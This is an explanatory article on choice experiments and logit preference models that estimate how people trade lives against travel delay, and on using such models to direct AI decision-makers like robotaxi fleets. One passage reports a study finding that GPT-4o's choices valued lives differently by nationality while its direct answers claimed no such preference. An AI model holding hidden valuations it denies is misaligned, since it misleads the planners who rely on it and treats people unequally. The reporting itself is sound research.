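# Learning how people trade lives against delay: choice data, preference models and their use in AI systems

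## Why an AI system would need a rate between lives and delay

Many transport decisions trade safety against time. A lower speed limit prevents some deaths but lengthens millions of journeys, and a detour around a dangerous junction does the same on a smaller scale. Economists, psychologists and transport researchers study how people make this trade-off, often by asking them to choose between imaginary transport plans and fitting a statistical model to the answers. The model, called a preference model, predicts which of two plans a person or group would pick. Some of these researchers now propose using preference models to direct AI systems that make such decisions.

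A company that runs driverless taxis has to set how fast they travel. Suppose it provides half a million rides a week, or 26 million a year, with one passenger in each. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it runs a service of roughly that size on American city streets, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a slower setting would add two minutes to each ride and prevent one death a year. The added delay would total about 870,000 hours a year. The most delay a company would accept to prevent one death is its exchange rate between lives and delay. If the company chooses the slower setting, its rate is at least 870,000 hours, and if it keeps the faster one, its rate is at most that.

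A single decision gives only a bound on the rate, but further decisions narrow the range. Suppose there is a third, slower setting that adds another two minutes to each ride and prevents one more death every four years. It would add about 3.5 million hours of delay for each additional death prevented. A company that stops at the middle setting has accepted 870,000 hours per death prevented and declined 3.5 million, so its rate lies between the two, even if nobody there ever wrote a number down.

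Rules that don't mention time still imply a rate between lives and delay. A fleet that always drives at the speed limit adopts the rate implied by the legislators' choice of limit. A fleet that never accepts any risk of death to save time has an infinite rate and could not drive at all. Separate rules can also imply conflicting rates. For example, a fleet's detours around difficult turns might add 2 million hours of delay per death prevented, while its engineers have refused to slow the cars near schools, which would add 400,000 hours per death prevented. By dropping some detours and slowing down near schools, they could prevent five deaths for each additional death on the routes without detours, with the same total delay. They would need to calculate both rates to notice this.

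Each human driver makes these choices alone and mostly without thinking, but software makes them for a whole fleet at once. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. The risk of any one turn is negligible, but over a large fleet the small risks add up to a significant number of expected injuries. Driving around the block avoids these injuries but takes longer. Merging onto a highway and taking a shortcut through a school zone involve the same tradeoff.

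Carmakers already sell speed settings of this kind. In October 2025 Electrek reported that Tesla had added a slow "Sloth" profile and then a fast "Mad Max" profile to its driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise. The US road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information about "Mad Max", according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. A year later the same regulator was evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. About 1,000 vehicles were involved, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

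Waymo's freeway service shows that time and safety can be traded in either direction. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) advertised the "ease and speed" of the new routes, which cut some ride times around San Francisco by as much as half, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways after three of them had driven into a construction zone and another had tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" but gave no figure for the hours riders would lose. A regulator faced with a recurring fault may well see no need for one. Riders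 still give up time for the added safety, and the announcement did not say how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify.

An AI system may have a rate even if nobody gave it one. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six language models sums of money for putting up with inconveniences. The average price for an hour's waiting was €4.56, but the models differed widely. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required more. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) inferred a value of travel time from GPT-4o's choices and found it close to human values overall, though nearer to that of people with higher incomes. Both studies traded time against money rather than lives, and the models they tested are now old. Even so, when a planner asks a language model for advice on a speed setting, the advice may reflect somebody's valuation of time without the planner knowing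 whose it is.

### Statistical lives

In the taxi example, slower cars slightly lower the risk for everyone on the road. These reductions add up to one fewer expected death, though no one can identify the person saved. Economists call the life saved a statistical life. Its value is the amount a population would pay for risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

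The current official US value of a statistical life is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). This is a price for small changes in risk across many people. It does not permit anyone to kill a particular person for $14.2 million, and a rescue team looking for a lost hiker does not stop once it has spent that much. Most people feel that an identified person in danger has claims on others that a spread of small risks does not. A rate learned from questions about statistical lives should not direct an AI system when a known person is in danger.

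The same department also sets a dollar value on travel time, and dividing the value of a statistical life by it gives a rate between lives and delay. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal value of personal travel time as $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. The value of a statistical life for 2024 is $13.7 million, so the rate is about 628,000 hours per death, or about 72 years. At that rate, the taxi company should reject the slower setting, which adds 870,000 hours of delay for each death it prevents. If the setting prevented two deaths a year, it would add 435,000 hours for each, and the company should adopt it.

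The quotient is uncertain, partly because the value of an hour depends on how it is spent. For personal trips between cities, the federal value is $28.20, which lowers the rate to about 486,000 hours per life, and an hour spent waiting for public transport counts double. The value of a life is also uncertain. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set it at $9.1 million but also required analysts to test $5.2 million and $12.9 million, a two-and-a-half-fold range that makes the number of hours vary by the same factor. A more basic problem is that the quotient combines what people would pay for safety with what they would pay for time, and nobody has asked those people whether they would exchange safety for time at the resulting rate. Researchers can ask them through choice experiments, which are surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options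 whose features are varied by design.

### Three kinds of delay

The main subject here is the kind of delay in the taxi example, where a great many people each lose a little time. Governments often face such delays because, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* states, "rules to enhance safety sometimes include provisions that slow travel".

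Waiting for care or aid differs from a delay that is only inconvenient. A patient may wait months for a kidney, and the wait itself can kill. Moving one patient up the list moves another down, so the choice sets one person's health against another's. It also raises questions of entitlement that a measure of delay in minutes does not capture. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, observe that a decision to treat one patient may lower the total benefit and still respect that patient's right to care.

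Delay can also mean the postponement of a rescue. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) discusses the complaint that research into the ethics of automated vehicles, if it slows their arrival, indirectly harms the people who die on the roads in the meantime. Waymo's figures give the complaint some support. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that the software and the cars keep changing, so older miles may be poor evidence about the current vehicle. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* estimates that a vehicle would need to drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. A regulator who waits for such proof is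 weighing deaths during the wait against deaths that a premature release might cause. A rate between lives and minutes doesn't help with that comparison, because both sides are measured in lives.

### Stated and revealed choices

Researchers can estimate the rate from what people do or from how they answer surveys. A driver who slows down in fog gives up minutes for safety, which economists call a revealed choice. Economists have also inferred a rate from American states' decisions to raise their speed limits. A stated choice is an answer to a survey question about options that may not exist yet.

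Revealed choices have real consequences, but they are hard to interpret. A driver who keeps to the speed limit may fear a fine more than a crash, and few drivers know how much risk an extra ten kilometres an hour adds. Behaviour also reflects prejudice. Himmelreich cites research suggesting that drivers' readiness to yield at a crosswalk may differ with the pedestrian's age, race and gender, a pattern that engineers should not copy into a fleet of automated vehicles. In a survey, the researcher can vary deaths while holding travel time fixed, or the reverse, to separate their effects. Respondents can also judge a plan for a whole road network instead of a trip of their own. The weakness of surveys is that the answers have no effect on actual deaths or delays.

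Researchers mostly avoid asking people directly how many hours of delay one life is worth, because few people have ever needed such a number and many would give a round figure or one that seemed decent. Choosing between two plans is more like voting and requires no arithmetic. Direct answers can also disagree with choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred exchange rates from language models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Yet the same model's answer to a direct question may be that it has no such preference. Choices can also shift with the wording of a question, so they are not always the better guide, but the chance that they differ from direct answers is a reason to collect them.

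The route from survey to machine then has five stages:

1. Researchers write *questions*, each showing two plans that differ in, say, deaths per year and minutes per trip.
2. Respondents make their *choices*.
3. A preference model finds the *weights*, the numbers for one death and for one minute, that best account for those choices.
4. The ratio of the two weights is the *exchange rate*. If one death weighs as much as 30 million minutes, the rate is 500,000 hours.
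5. A designer turns the weights into a *decision rule*, for example to adopt any slower setting that costs less than 500,000 hours per death prevented.

Researchers used a Dutch choice experiment on traffic deaths and travel time first to study how people trade one against the other, and later to build a model for an AI decision-maker.

### Whether public preferences should decide

Some researchers would let the public's weights guide the system. Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Models of Moral Decision Making*, call moral choice models "an obvious candidate to equip artificial agents with a human-inspired moral compass". Supporters argue that the people who will bear the risk and the delay ought to have a say in the rate, and that a survey reaches thousands who would never attend a public hearing. Without a survey, they argue, the rate is set by a handful of engineers or by a company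 that wants short rides. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, list other benefits that supporters claim, including speed, scale and relief from the limits of human attention. Teams have already trained models on people's judgments about crashes, food donations and kidney exchange.

Others would let the weights inform experts and lawmakers but not bind them. Himmelreich gives several reasons. People's preferences can be unfair. Surveys measure disagreement without showing how to resolve it, and a majority's view may not be enough to justify forcing everyone to comply. People also favour themselves; for example, passengers want a car that protects them at the expense of others. Himmelreich therefore treats the balance between safety and mobility as a political decision, which needs a legitimate authority as well as good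 data. He suggests government regulation, public deliberation or letting passengers set some of the driving parameters. Letting passengers choose has a limit, though, because a passenger who picks a faster setting also puts nearby cyclists at greater risk.

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, and the results give some support to this more cautious view. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful there, but 17 wanted it used carefully, with significant human oversight. Four changed their opinions during the interview, which poses a difficulty for a method that assumes stable preferences. The sample is tiny and the subject is not traffic, so these numbers are weak evidence on their own. Smeele and colleagues also warn that a weighted-sum model may misdescribe people who decide by rules or emotions, and that policy based on it may then go wrong.

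A third position is that lives should not be traded against time at all. Many people regard the exchange as a taboo trade-off, one that swaps something sacred for something ordinary. The 870,000 hours in the taxi example come to about 99 years, but they are spread across passengers who each lose two minutes a ride. On this view, no number of small annoyances adds up to a harm as grave as a death. The usual reply is that the fleet must travel at some speed, and every speed implies a rate. But a legislature could cap the risk that any one person has to bear and let the speed follow from the cap. An outsider could still calculate the rate afterwards, but the legislature would not have used it to choose the rule. The cap would also protect people who might otherwise face more danger even as total deaths fell. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* reports Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in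 overall deaths may be unethical if more cyclists die, a concern that a single rate per death leaves out because it is the same whoever dies.

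## How the choice questions are built

In February 2017, 99 Dutch car commuters each gave their opinion on 16 versions of a national transport plan. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, wanted to know whether people object to exchanging lives for money or time, over and above the weight they give to each. One of the 16 questions, in paraphrase, described a plan with these effects:

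| Effect of the plan | Change from today |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ownership tax, for every car owner including you | 300 euros a year less |
| Travel time, for every car commuter including you | 20 minutes per working day less |
| Serious traffic injuries in the Netherlands | 100 a year more |
| Traffic deaths in the Netherlands | 5 a year more |

Respondents then said whether they supported or opposed the plan. The other 15 questions had the same four rows and amounts, but a different mix of "more" and "less".

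The respondents were 63 men and 36 women from a commercial survey panel, with an average age of 49. All of them drove to work at least three times a week, and they received a small payment for about 15 minutes' work. The researchers aimed for a rough match with regular Dutch car commuters, not with the Dutch public. Everyone in the sample therefore stood to gain from a faster drive, while cyclists and pedestrians, who also die in traffic, were included only if they drove to work as well. The survey did not specify whether respondents might be among the dead or injured themselves, so some answers may reflect concern for their own safety. That concern was probably small, because the change was five deaths a year in a whole country.

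### Attributes and levels

A designer first chooses the attributes, the features that vary from question to question. Chorus and colleagues picked deaths and injuries as things people tend to hold sacred, and tax and travel time as ordinary things. Earlier psychology research supported their labels for deaths, injuries and tax. They had no such support for travel time, and they did not ask respondents whether they considered it ordinary.

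Other researchers let respondents help choose the list of features. In their interviews about kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues first asked open questions about which features of a patient should and should not count. They then raised further features one by one, and built the first comparison from two features that the respondent had called relevant.

The list of attributes has to be short because people tire. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which presents a tool for building such surveys, sets a limit of six on the grounds that fatigue rises sharply beyond that. But respondents may make assumptions about attributes the designer omits. For example, a Dutch commuter might have assumed that any big transport plan would harm the environment. The model can treat this as a general leaning against plans if people assume it about every plan, but if they assume it only about plans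 that shorten journeys, it will distort the weight on travel time.

The next step is to set the levels, which are the values each attribute can take. The Dutch researchers ran a pilot in which 30 people answered the questions and then discussed their answers in an interview. They used the results to choose levels that were realistic and would make each attribute matter about equally. This balance is needed because answers show how people trade lives against time only when the options are close enough for people to hesitate or disagree. If a plan saved every commuter one minute a day but caused 500 extra deaths a year, almost everyone would oppose it, and their answers would reveal almost nothing about the value of a minute.

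In the Dutch data, a tax change of 300 euros mattered roughly as much as five deaths because the researchers had looked for amounts that would balance. This doesn't show that commuters care as much about their tax bill as about human life. If the questions had used 50 deaths, deaths would have dominated. The balance was only approximate, and in the final estimates the heaviest attribute, injuries, counted about twice as much as the lightest, travel time. The useful results are the weights per death and per minute, calculated by dividing each attribute's weight by the amounts used in the questions. The survey stated minutes for each commuter but deaths for the whole country, so calculating a rate in hours per death also requires the number of commuters.

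A pilot can show that the first guess at the levels was wrong. For *Valuing casualty risk reductions from estimated baseline risk*, Veisten, Flügel and colleagues (2013) tested a Norwegian survey about car routes on 156 drivers. The number of casualties on a route varied by up to 50% either way, and drivers took the safer route in almost 80% of the choices because the extra cost and time were too small to balance the gain in safety. The researchers cut the range to 30% for the main survey.

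The number of levels matters as well as their size. With only "20 minutes more" and "20 minutes less", the Dutch data cannot show whether a second 20 minutes would matter as much as the first. Chorus and colleagues acknowledge that the data also cannot show whether a 20-minute loss matters more to people than a 20-minute gain.

### From combinations to questions

Four attributes with two levels each can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. A survey that uses every combination has a full factorial design. The Dutch survey could use one because it compared each plan with the same alternative, the present situation, and so needed only 16 questions. Pairing the plans with one another would have required 120 questions.

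The number of possible questions grows quickly with more levels. Pérez-Troncoso (2025), in *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments*, gives the example of a medical treatment with four attributes, three with three levels and one with two, which makes 54 possible treatments and 1,431 possible pairs. No respondent will answer 1,431 questions, so most researchers select a small part of the full set.

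The older way to select questions was to look for an orthogonal design, in which the attributes vary independently. If deaths fell in every question where travel time rose, nobody could separate their effects. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026) lists two further principles: each level should appear equally often, and the options within a question should share as few levels as possible.

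These rules ignore how people are likely to answer, which affects how much can be learned from a question. In the logit model, the odds of a choice depend on the difference between the options' weighted sums. A question with two options then provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 for an evenly balanced question, where p = 0.5. In the Dutch survey, 98% of respondents supported the plan that improved all four attributes. At p = 0.98, p(1 − p) is about 0.02, so a balanced question provides almost 13 times as much information.

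A D-efficient design applies this reasoning to the whole survey. Write d for the list of differences between the two options in one question, such as −20 minutes and +5 deaths. The information from all the questions together is

I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where the sum runs over the questions. The inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so a small inverse means precise estimates. To compare designs by a single number, researchers take the determinant of the inverse and then its K-th root, where K is the number of weights. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) defines this number as the D-error. Software starts from a trial set of questions and keeps swapping levels or options to lower it.

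Because p depends on the weights that the survey is meant to measure, researchers usually run a pilot first and use its rough estimates as provisional weights, or priors. Without a pilot, they can set the priors to zero, which assumes that every question is balanced. A Bayesian version averages the D-error over a range of plausible weights, in case the pilot is misleading. Pérez-Troncoso's software can update the design after every respondent, or after every five, so that later respondents get better questions.

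A survey can use just a small fraction of the possible questions. *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease* narrowed 23,220 possible pairs to 16 questions, divided between two versions of the survey. *Public Preferences for Exit Strategies From COVID-19 Lockdown in Germany* also used 16 questions, but asked each person only four. It cites earlier research suggesting that people can handle about ten at a time, which is fewer than the Dutch commuters were asked.

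| Survey | Possible questions | Questions used | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chorus and colleagues, Dutch transport plans | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Veisten and colleagues, Norwegian car routes | 125 | 96 | 6 |
| *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease* | 23,220 | 16 | 8, plus 2 checks |
| *Public Preferences for Exit Strategies From COVID-19 Lockdown in Germany* | 23,220 | 16 | 4 |

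The main drawback of these short surveys is that they can't show how attributes interact. The German design could estimate a weight for each attribute but not whether one attribute matters more in the presence of another, and the kidney survey was designed on the assumption that such effects were negligible. Chorus and colleagues could not assume this, because they hypothesized that a tax cut or a shorter drive loses some of its appeal when it comes with more deaths. They chose the full factorial for the best chance of separating this effect from the attributes' individual weights.

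This design produced some strange questions. Several Dutch plans reduced injuries while increasing deaths, and two involved no trade-off because everything got better or everything got worse. The researchers warned respondents that odd combinations would appear and asked them to take these seriously anyway. Questions with an obvious answer can help catch people who aren't paying attention. The kidney survey included one on purpose, along with a repeated question, and its researchers considered excluding anyone who failed either check. Chorus and colleagues kept the few answers that favoured the worse option.

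It is less clear how much D-efficiency improves results in practice. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial that compared an orthogonal design with a D-efficient one among patients with schizophrenia. An overall test found no difference between the estimated weights. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that efficiency is worthless, because a better design should make the weights more precise without changing their values. The researchers thought it more urgent to learn how a design affects the people answering. Balanced questions are also harder to answer. The Dutch commuters, who rated each question for difficulty, found those with an obvious or nearly obvious answer relatively easy. An efficient design may therefore lose some of its theoretical advantage if people give tired or careless answers.

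### The status quo and the option to decline

Dutch respondents could support a plan or oppose it, and the survey made clear that opposing it meant keeping the present situation. They could not answer "neither" or "don't know".

There is a good argument for forcing respondents to choose. *Preferences of psychotherapists for blended care in Germany* left out the option to decline because it aimed to estimate the rates at which people exchange one attribute for another, not to forecast how many would adopt a product. A forced answer provides much more information about those rates than a refusal does. The drawback is that people can choose the current situation for different reasons. One commuter may have compared the numbers and preferred today's, another may distrust big government plans, and a third may think the whole question indecent. The model can include a general preference for the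 status quo, but it cannot separate these reasons.

The Norwegian survey let drivers decline both routes. Of the 2,342 who completed it, 52 declined every time. Veisten and colleagues dropped these people, along with 272 other answers in which drivers had called both routes irrelevant or given some other reason, because models that included the refusals produced inconsistent results. The refusals therefore had no influence on the final weights.

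### Trips, patients and policies

The Dutch questions asked respondents to judge a plan for the country as voters, while the Norwegian questions were based on trips that drivers had made. Each driver gave the time and cost of a recent trip of at least ten minutes, then chose one route from each of a set of pairs, whose times and costs varied around those of the real trip. Researchers call this a pivoted design. It makes the questions concrete because respondents don't have to imagine an unfamiliar journey.

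Safety was harder to pivot, because drivers don't know how many people are killed or seriously injured on the roads they use, so Veisten and colleagues estimated the number. They converted the reported time into a distance at Norway's average driving speed of 45 km an hour, estimated how busy the road was from the driver's home municipality and own description, and applied national accident rates. A driver who reported an hour's trip on busy roads would see a starting figure of 14 deaths and serious injuries a year, which the questions varied between about 10 and 18. On quiet roads the starting figure was 6. Just over half of the drivers thought their figure was too high. The researchers had set the figures on the high side to leave room to vary them.

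Combining deaths with injuries kept the questions simple, but to get a value for a death alone, the researchers had to assume how many serious injuries equal one death. They took a ratio of five to one from earlier studies. The Dutch survey listed deaths and injuries separately, which makes it possible to estimate the ratio from respondents' answers.

Surveys about medical allocation often ask respondents to compare people. In the kidney interviews, the first question described two patients who differed in only two features, one favouring each patient. An allocation system can use such answers directly because it ranks patients. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that questions about single cases leave out priorities that concern the whole set of decisions. For example, someone may want a system to avoid placing a disproportionate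 share of the harm on one group, but a question about one decision doesn't show the others needed to judge this. They prove that answers about single cases cannot reveal some priorities of this kind, however many questions people answer.

Comparing whole policies avoids part of this problem. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked people to choose between rules for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. They simulated 25 rules on British data and showed respondents the outcomes, including survival and access to a bed for each of six age groups. Because every option was the simulated result of an actual rule, respondents never had to judge a combination of outcomes that no hospital could deliver. The Dutch plans were not guaranteed to be achievable. They also gave only national totals,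 so a respondent who would accept more deaths among drivers but not among cyclists could not say so.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

All 99 Dutch commuters answered the same questions. In active learning, by contrast, an algorithm picks each person's next question based on the answers so far.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know one commuter's exchange rate and assumes it lies between zero and 1.6 million hours of delay per death prevented. The first question describes a plan that adds 800,000 hours of delay per death prevented. If the commuter supports it, the next plan adds 1.2 million. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to 50,000 hours. A random list would waste questions on plans at 200,000 or 400,000 hours, even though the researcher could already predict that the commuter would support them. With several attributes, the algorithm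 tracks many possible sets of weights instead of a single range, but it still looks for the question whose answer would rule out the most sets.

In the same example, suppose the commuter's true rate is 500,000 hours and the first answer was a mistake. Every later question then falls above 800,000 hours, so the commuter opposes every plan and the estimate ends up just above 800,000. Practical methods guard against this by treating answers as evidence that may be wrong, though they still rely on earlier answers.

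In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined when active learning works for moral questions. They simulated respondents with known weights on 3 to 15 features, asked each up to 50 questions, and checked how well the learned weights predicted 1,000 further choices. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One picked the question closest to the model's current dividing line between the two answers. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

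As long as preferences stayed fixed and the model had the right form, both active methods beat random questions. The researchers then broke these assumptions one at a time:

- *Changing preferences.* Some simulated respondents changed their weights partway through, as people may do when they first think about an unfamiliar problem. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method was usually ahead of random questions again within 10 to 20 more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse.
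- *The wrong model.* Some respondents followed if-then rules or used information that the survey lacked, while the algorithm still assumed a weighted sum. The larger the mismatch, the smaller the advantage of active learning, until it disappeared.
- *Noise.* When respondents had stable weights but sometimes slipped in answering, the Bayesian method kept its lead, in one case from about the twentieth question. When the weights themselves wobbled from one question to the next, active learning gave almost no benefit.

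These are simulations, so they show which conditions matter but not how often real people meet them. A survey about deaths and delay has few attributes, which favours active learning. But most respondents will never have considered this trade-off, and may form a view only as they answer. Some may also follow a rule, such as opposing any plan that increases deaths. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers if the researcher expects them to be unstable.

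Tests with real people have been more encouraging. Johnston and colleagues gave 193 online workers ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, with the order of the two sets randomized, and used each set of answers to recommend a policy for deciding who gets an intensive-care bed. The workers then chose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on adaptive questions and 61 chose the other. That is a clear lead, but the workers spent an average of six and a half minutes on the whole survey, which is not long for weighing policies with 16 features. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*) needed about 40 adaptive questions for each of 26 people. In their simulations, random questions had not reached the same precision after 250.

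Two other results from 2026 concern questions that people find hard to answer. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* describes a method that avoids ambiguous comparisons because the answers are unreliable. Flanigan and Si instead let people report that they are undecided. In the invented example, a commuter who can't decide about the plan at 800,000 hours has almost stated an exchange rate. In one of their simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used such reports brought its total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2, after about 25 questions. A learner that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100, and one that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. The simulated respondents reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si warn that real ones might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

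Active learning also makes data harder to reuse. Every Dutch commuter answered every question, so *Computer Says I Don't Know* could later fit a quite different model to the same 1,584 answers, for use in an AI decision-maker. An active-learning algorithm picks the questions most informative for its own model, and Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that data gathered this way can generalise poorly. If the algorithm's model turns out to be wrong, the questions needed to find a better one may never have been asked.

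## From choices to weights, and from weights to minutes per life

Some of the information in the Dutch answers is visible without a model. The survey contained four pairs of plans in which both plans had the same effects on tax and injuries. In each pair, one plan added 20 minutes to every car commuter's working day and prevented five deaths a year, while the other saved 20 minutes and caused five more deaths. The table shows the share of the 99 commuters who supported each plan, as Chorus and colleagues reported it, with their model's prediction in brackets.

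| Effect of both plans on tax and injuries | Slower, five fewer deaths | Faster, five more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tax, fewer injuries | 81% (81%) | 69% (71%) |
| Higher tax, fewer injuries | 44% (37%) | 22% (26%) |
| Lower tax, more injuries | 30% (31%) | 29% (21%) |
| Higher tax, more injuries | 4% (6%) | 5% (4%) |

The commuters favored the slower, safer plan by a wide margin in the first two rows and were about evenly split in the others. Overall, five deaths mattered more to them than 20 minutes a day. Estimating how much more requires a model that uses all 16 questions together.

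### The logit model

The logit model gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive the option is to a respondent. One part of the utility is a weighted sum, V, of the changes a plan would bring. Chorus and colleagues coded an increase in an attribute as +1 and a decrease as −1, and estimated

V(plan) = −0.98 × tax − 0.52 × time − 1.11 × injuries − 0.79 × deaths.

All four weights are negative because people prefer less of each attribute. The present situation, which involves no changes, has a constant of 0.93 because respondents favoured it more than the attributes can explain.

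The other part of the utility is a random error, ε, which covers whatever the sum leaves out, including mistakes, considerations missing from the survey and differences between respondents. A respondent supports the plan if V(plan) + ε(plan) is greater than V(now) + ε(now). Researchers cannot observe the errors, so they can only predict the probability of support.

That probability depends on how the errors are distributed. The logit model assumes that each error is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Write D for V(plan) − V(now). If the plan's error is z, the plan wins whenever the other error is below z + D. Averaging the probability of this over all values of z gives

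P(support) = ∫ e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)) exp(−e^(−(z + D))) dz.

Substituting t = e^(−z) turns the integral into ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−D))) dt, from zero to infinity, so

P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)).

When the two sums are equal, D is zero and the probability is 0.5. Each unit increase in D multiplies the odds of support by e, or about 2.7.

For the plan that lowers tax and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths, the sum is 0.98 + 0.52 − 1.11 − 0.79 = −0.40. Subtracting 0.93 for the present situation gives D = −1.33, and the formula predicts 21% support. Actual support was 29%, so this was one of the larger errors. Across all 16 plans, the predictions were off by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

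Gumbel errors are used mainly because they lead to a simple formula, the logit. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, and for two options its predictions are nearly identical to the logit model's. The logit formula can also be justified without mentioning errors. According to *Logit* (2009), a chapter of Kenneth Train's textbook on choice models, Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities. In 1974 McFadden proved that the formula in turn implies Gumbel-type errors.

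To find the weights, software tries out different values. Any set of weights gives a probability for each of the 1,584 answers, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the data. The best estimates are the weights that make it as large as possible. Because the product is tiny, the software maximises its logarithm,

ℓ = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

where y is 1 for "support" and 0 for "oppose". If the constant and all the weights are zero, every answer has a probability of 0.5 and ℓ is −1,097.9. The best weights raise it to −721.2, which is like giving each actual answer a probability of 63% instead of 50%. At the maximum, average predicted support also matches average actual support for each level of each attribute. The eight plans with fewer deaths, for example, had average support of 48% both in the model and in the survey.

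### The same formula in AI training

Developers of chatbots collect very similar data. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which gives a score r to any response, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

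Replacing r with V gives the formula for the Dutch plans. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from the same Gumbel errors, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a binary logit model. The training method is also the same, since developers minimise the average of −ln P over the raters' choices, which is equivalent to maximising ℓ. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper by Zermelo about chess, where the scores measure players' strength.

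The Dutch model has four weights and a constant, so anyone can look up how much a death counts. A reward model is usually a large neural network that scores text, with no separate weight for a death or a minute. To find its exchange rate between deaths and minutes, a researcher would have to give it many descriptions of outcomes and work backwards from the scores.

Reward models also make the same assumptions as the logit model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and comparisons are independent, no matter who makes them. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

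### Why only ratios of weights have meaning

A weight of −0.79 is hard to interpret on its own, because its size depends on how noisy the answers are. The full formula contains a scale parameter, μ:

P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μD)).

Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that as μ approaches zero, people become equally likely to choose either option, and as μ grows without limit, they always choose the option with the larger sum. Researchers can estimate only the product of μ and each weight from choices. For example, people with a weight of −0.79 for deaths and a μ of 1 would answer exactly like people with all their weights twice as large and a μ of 0.5.

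Researchers therefore set μ to 1, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that μ is also 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. This expresses the weights relative to the size of the noise. The difference between two standard Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the 0.52 shift from an extra 20 minutes a day is less than a third of a standard deviation.

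In the Dutch data, the estimated weights changed with the model even though the commuters' preferences did not. Chorus and colleagues also fitted a model that let each respondent have a general leaning for or against plans. The weight on deaths went from −0.79 to −0.88 and the weight on time from −0.52 to −0.58, both about 11% larger in magnitude, so the ratio between them stayed the same. The weights grew because they are measured relative to the remaining noise, and the second model accounted for some of the variation that the first had treated as error.

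For this reason, raw weights aren't comparable across groups or surveys. If older drivers had a weight of −1.0 for deaths and younger drivers −0.5, the younger drivers might care half as much about deaths, or they might answer less consistently. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, give published examples of researchers misreading their estimates because they overlooked scale. Dividing one weight by another from the same model cancels μ and avoids the problem.

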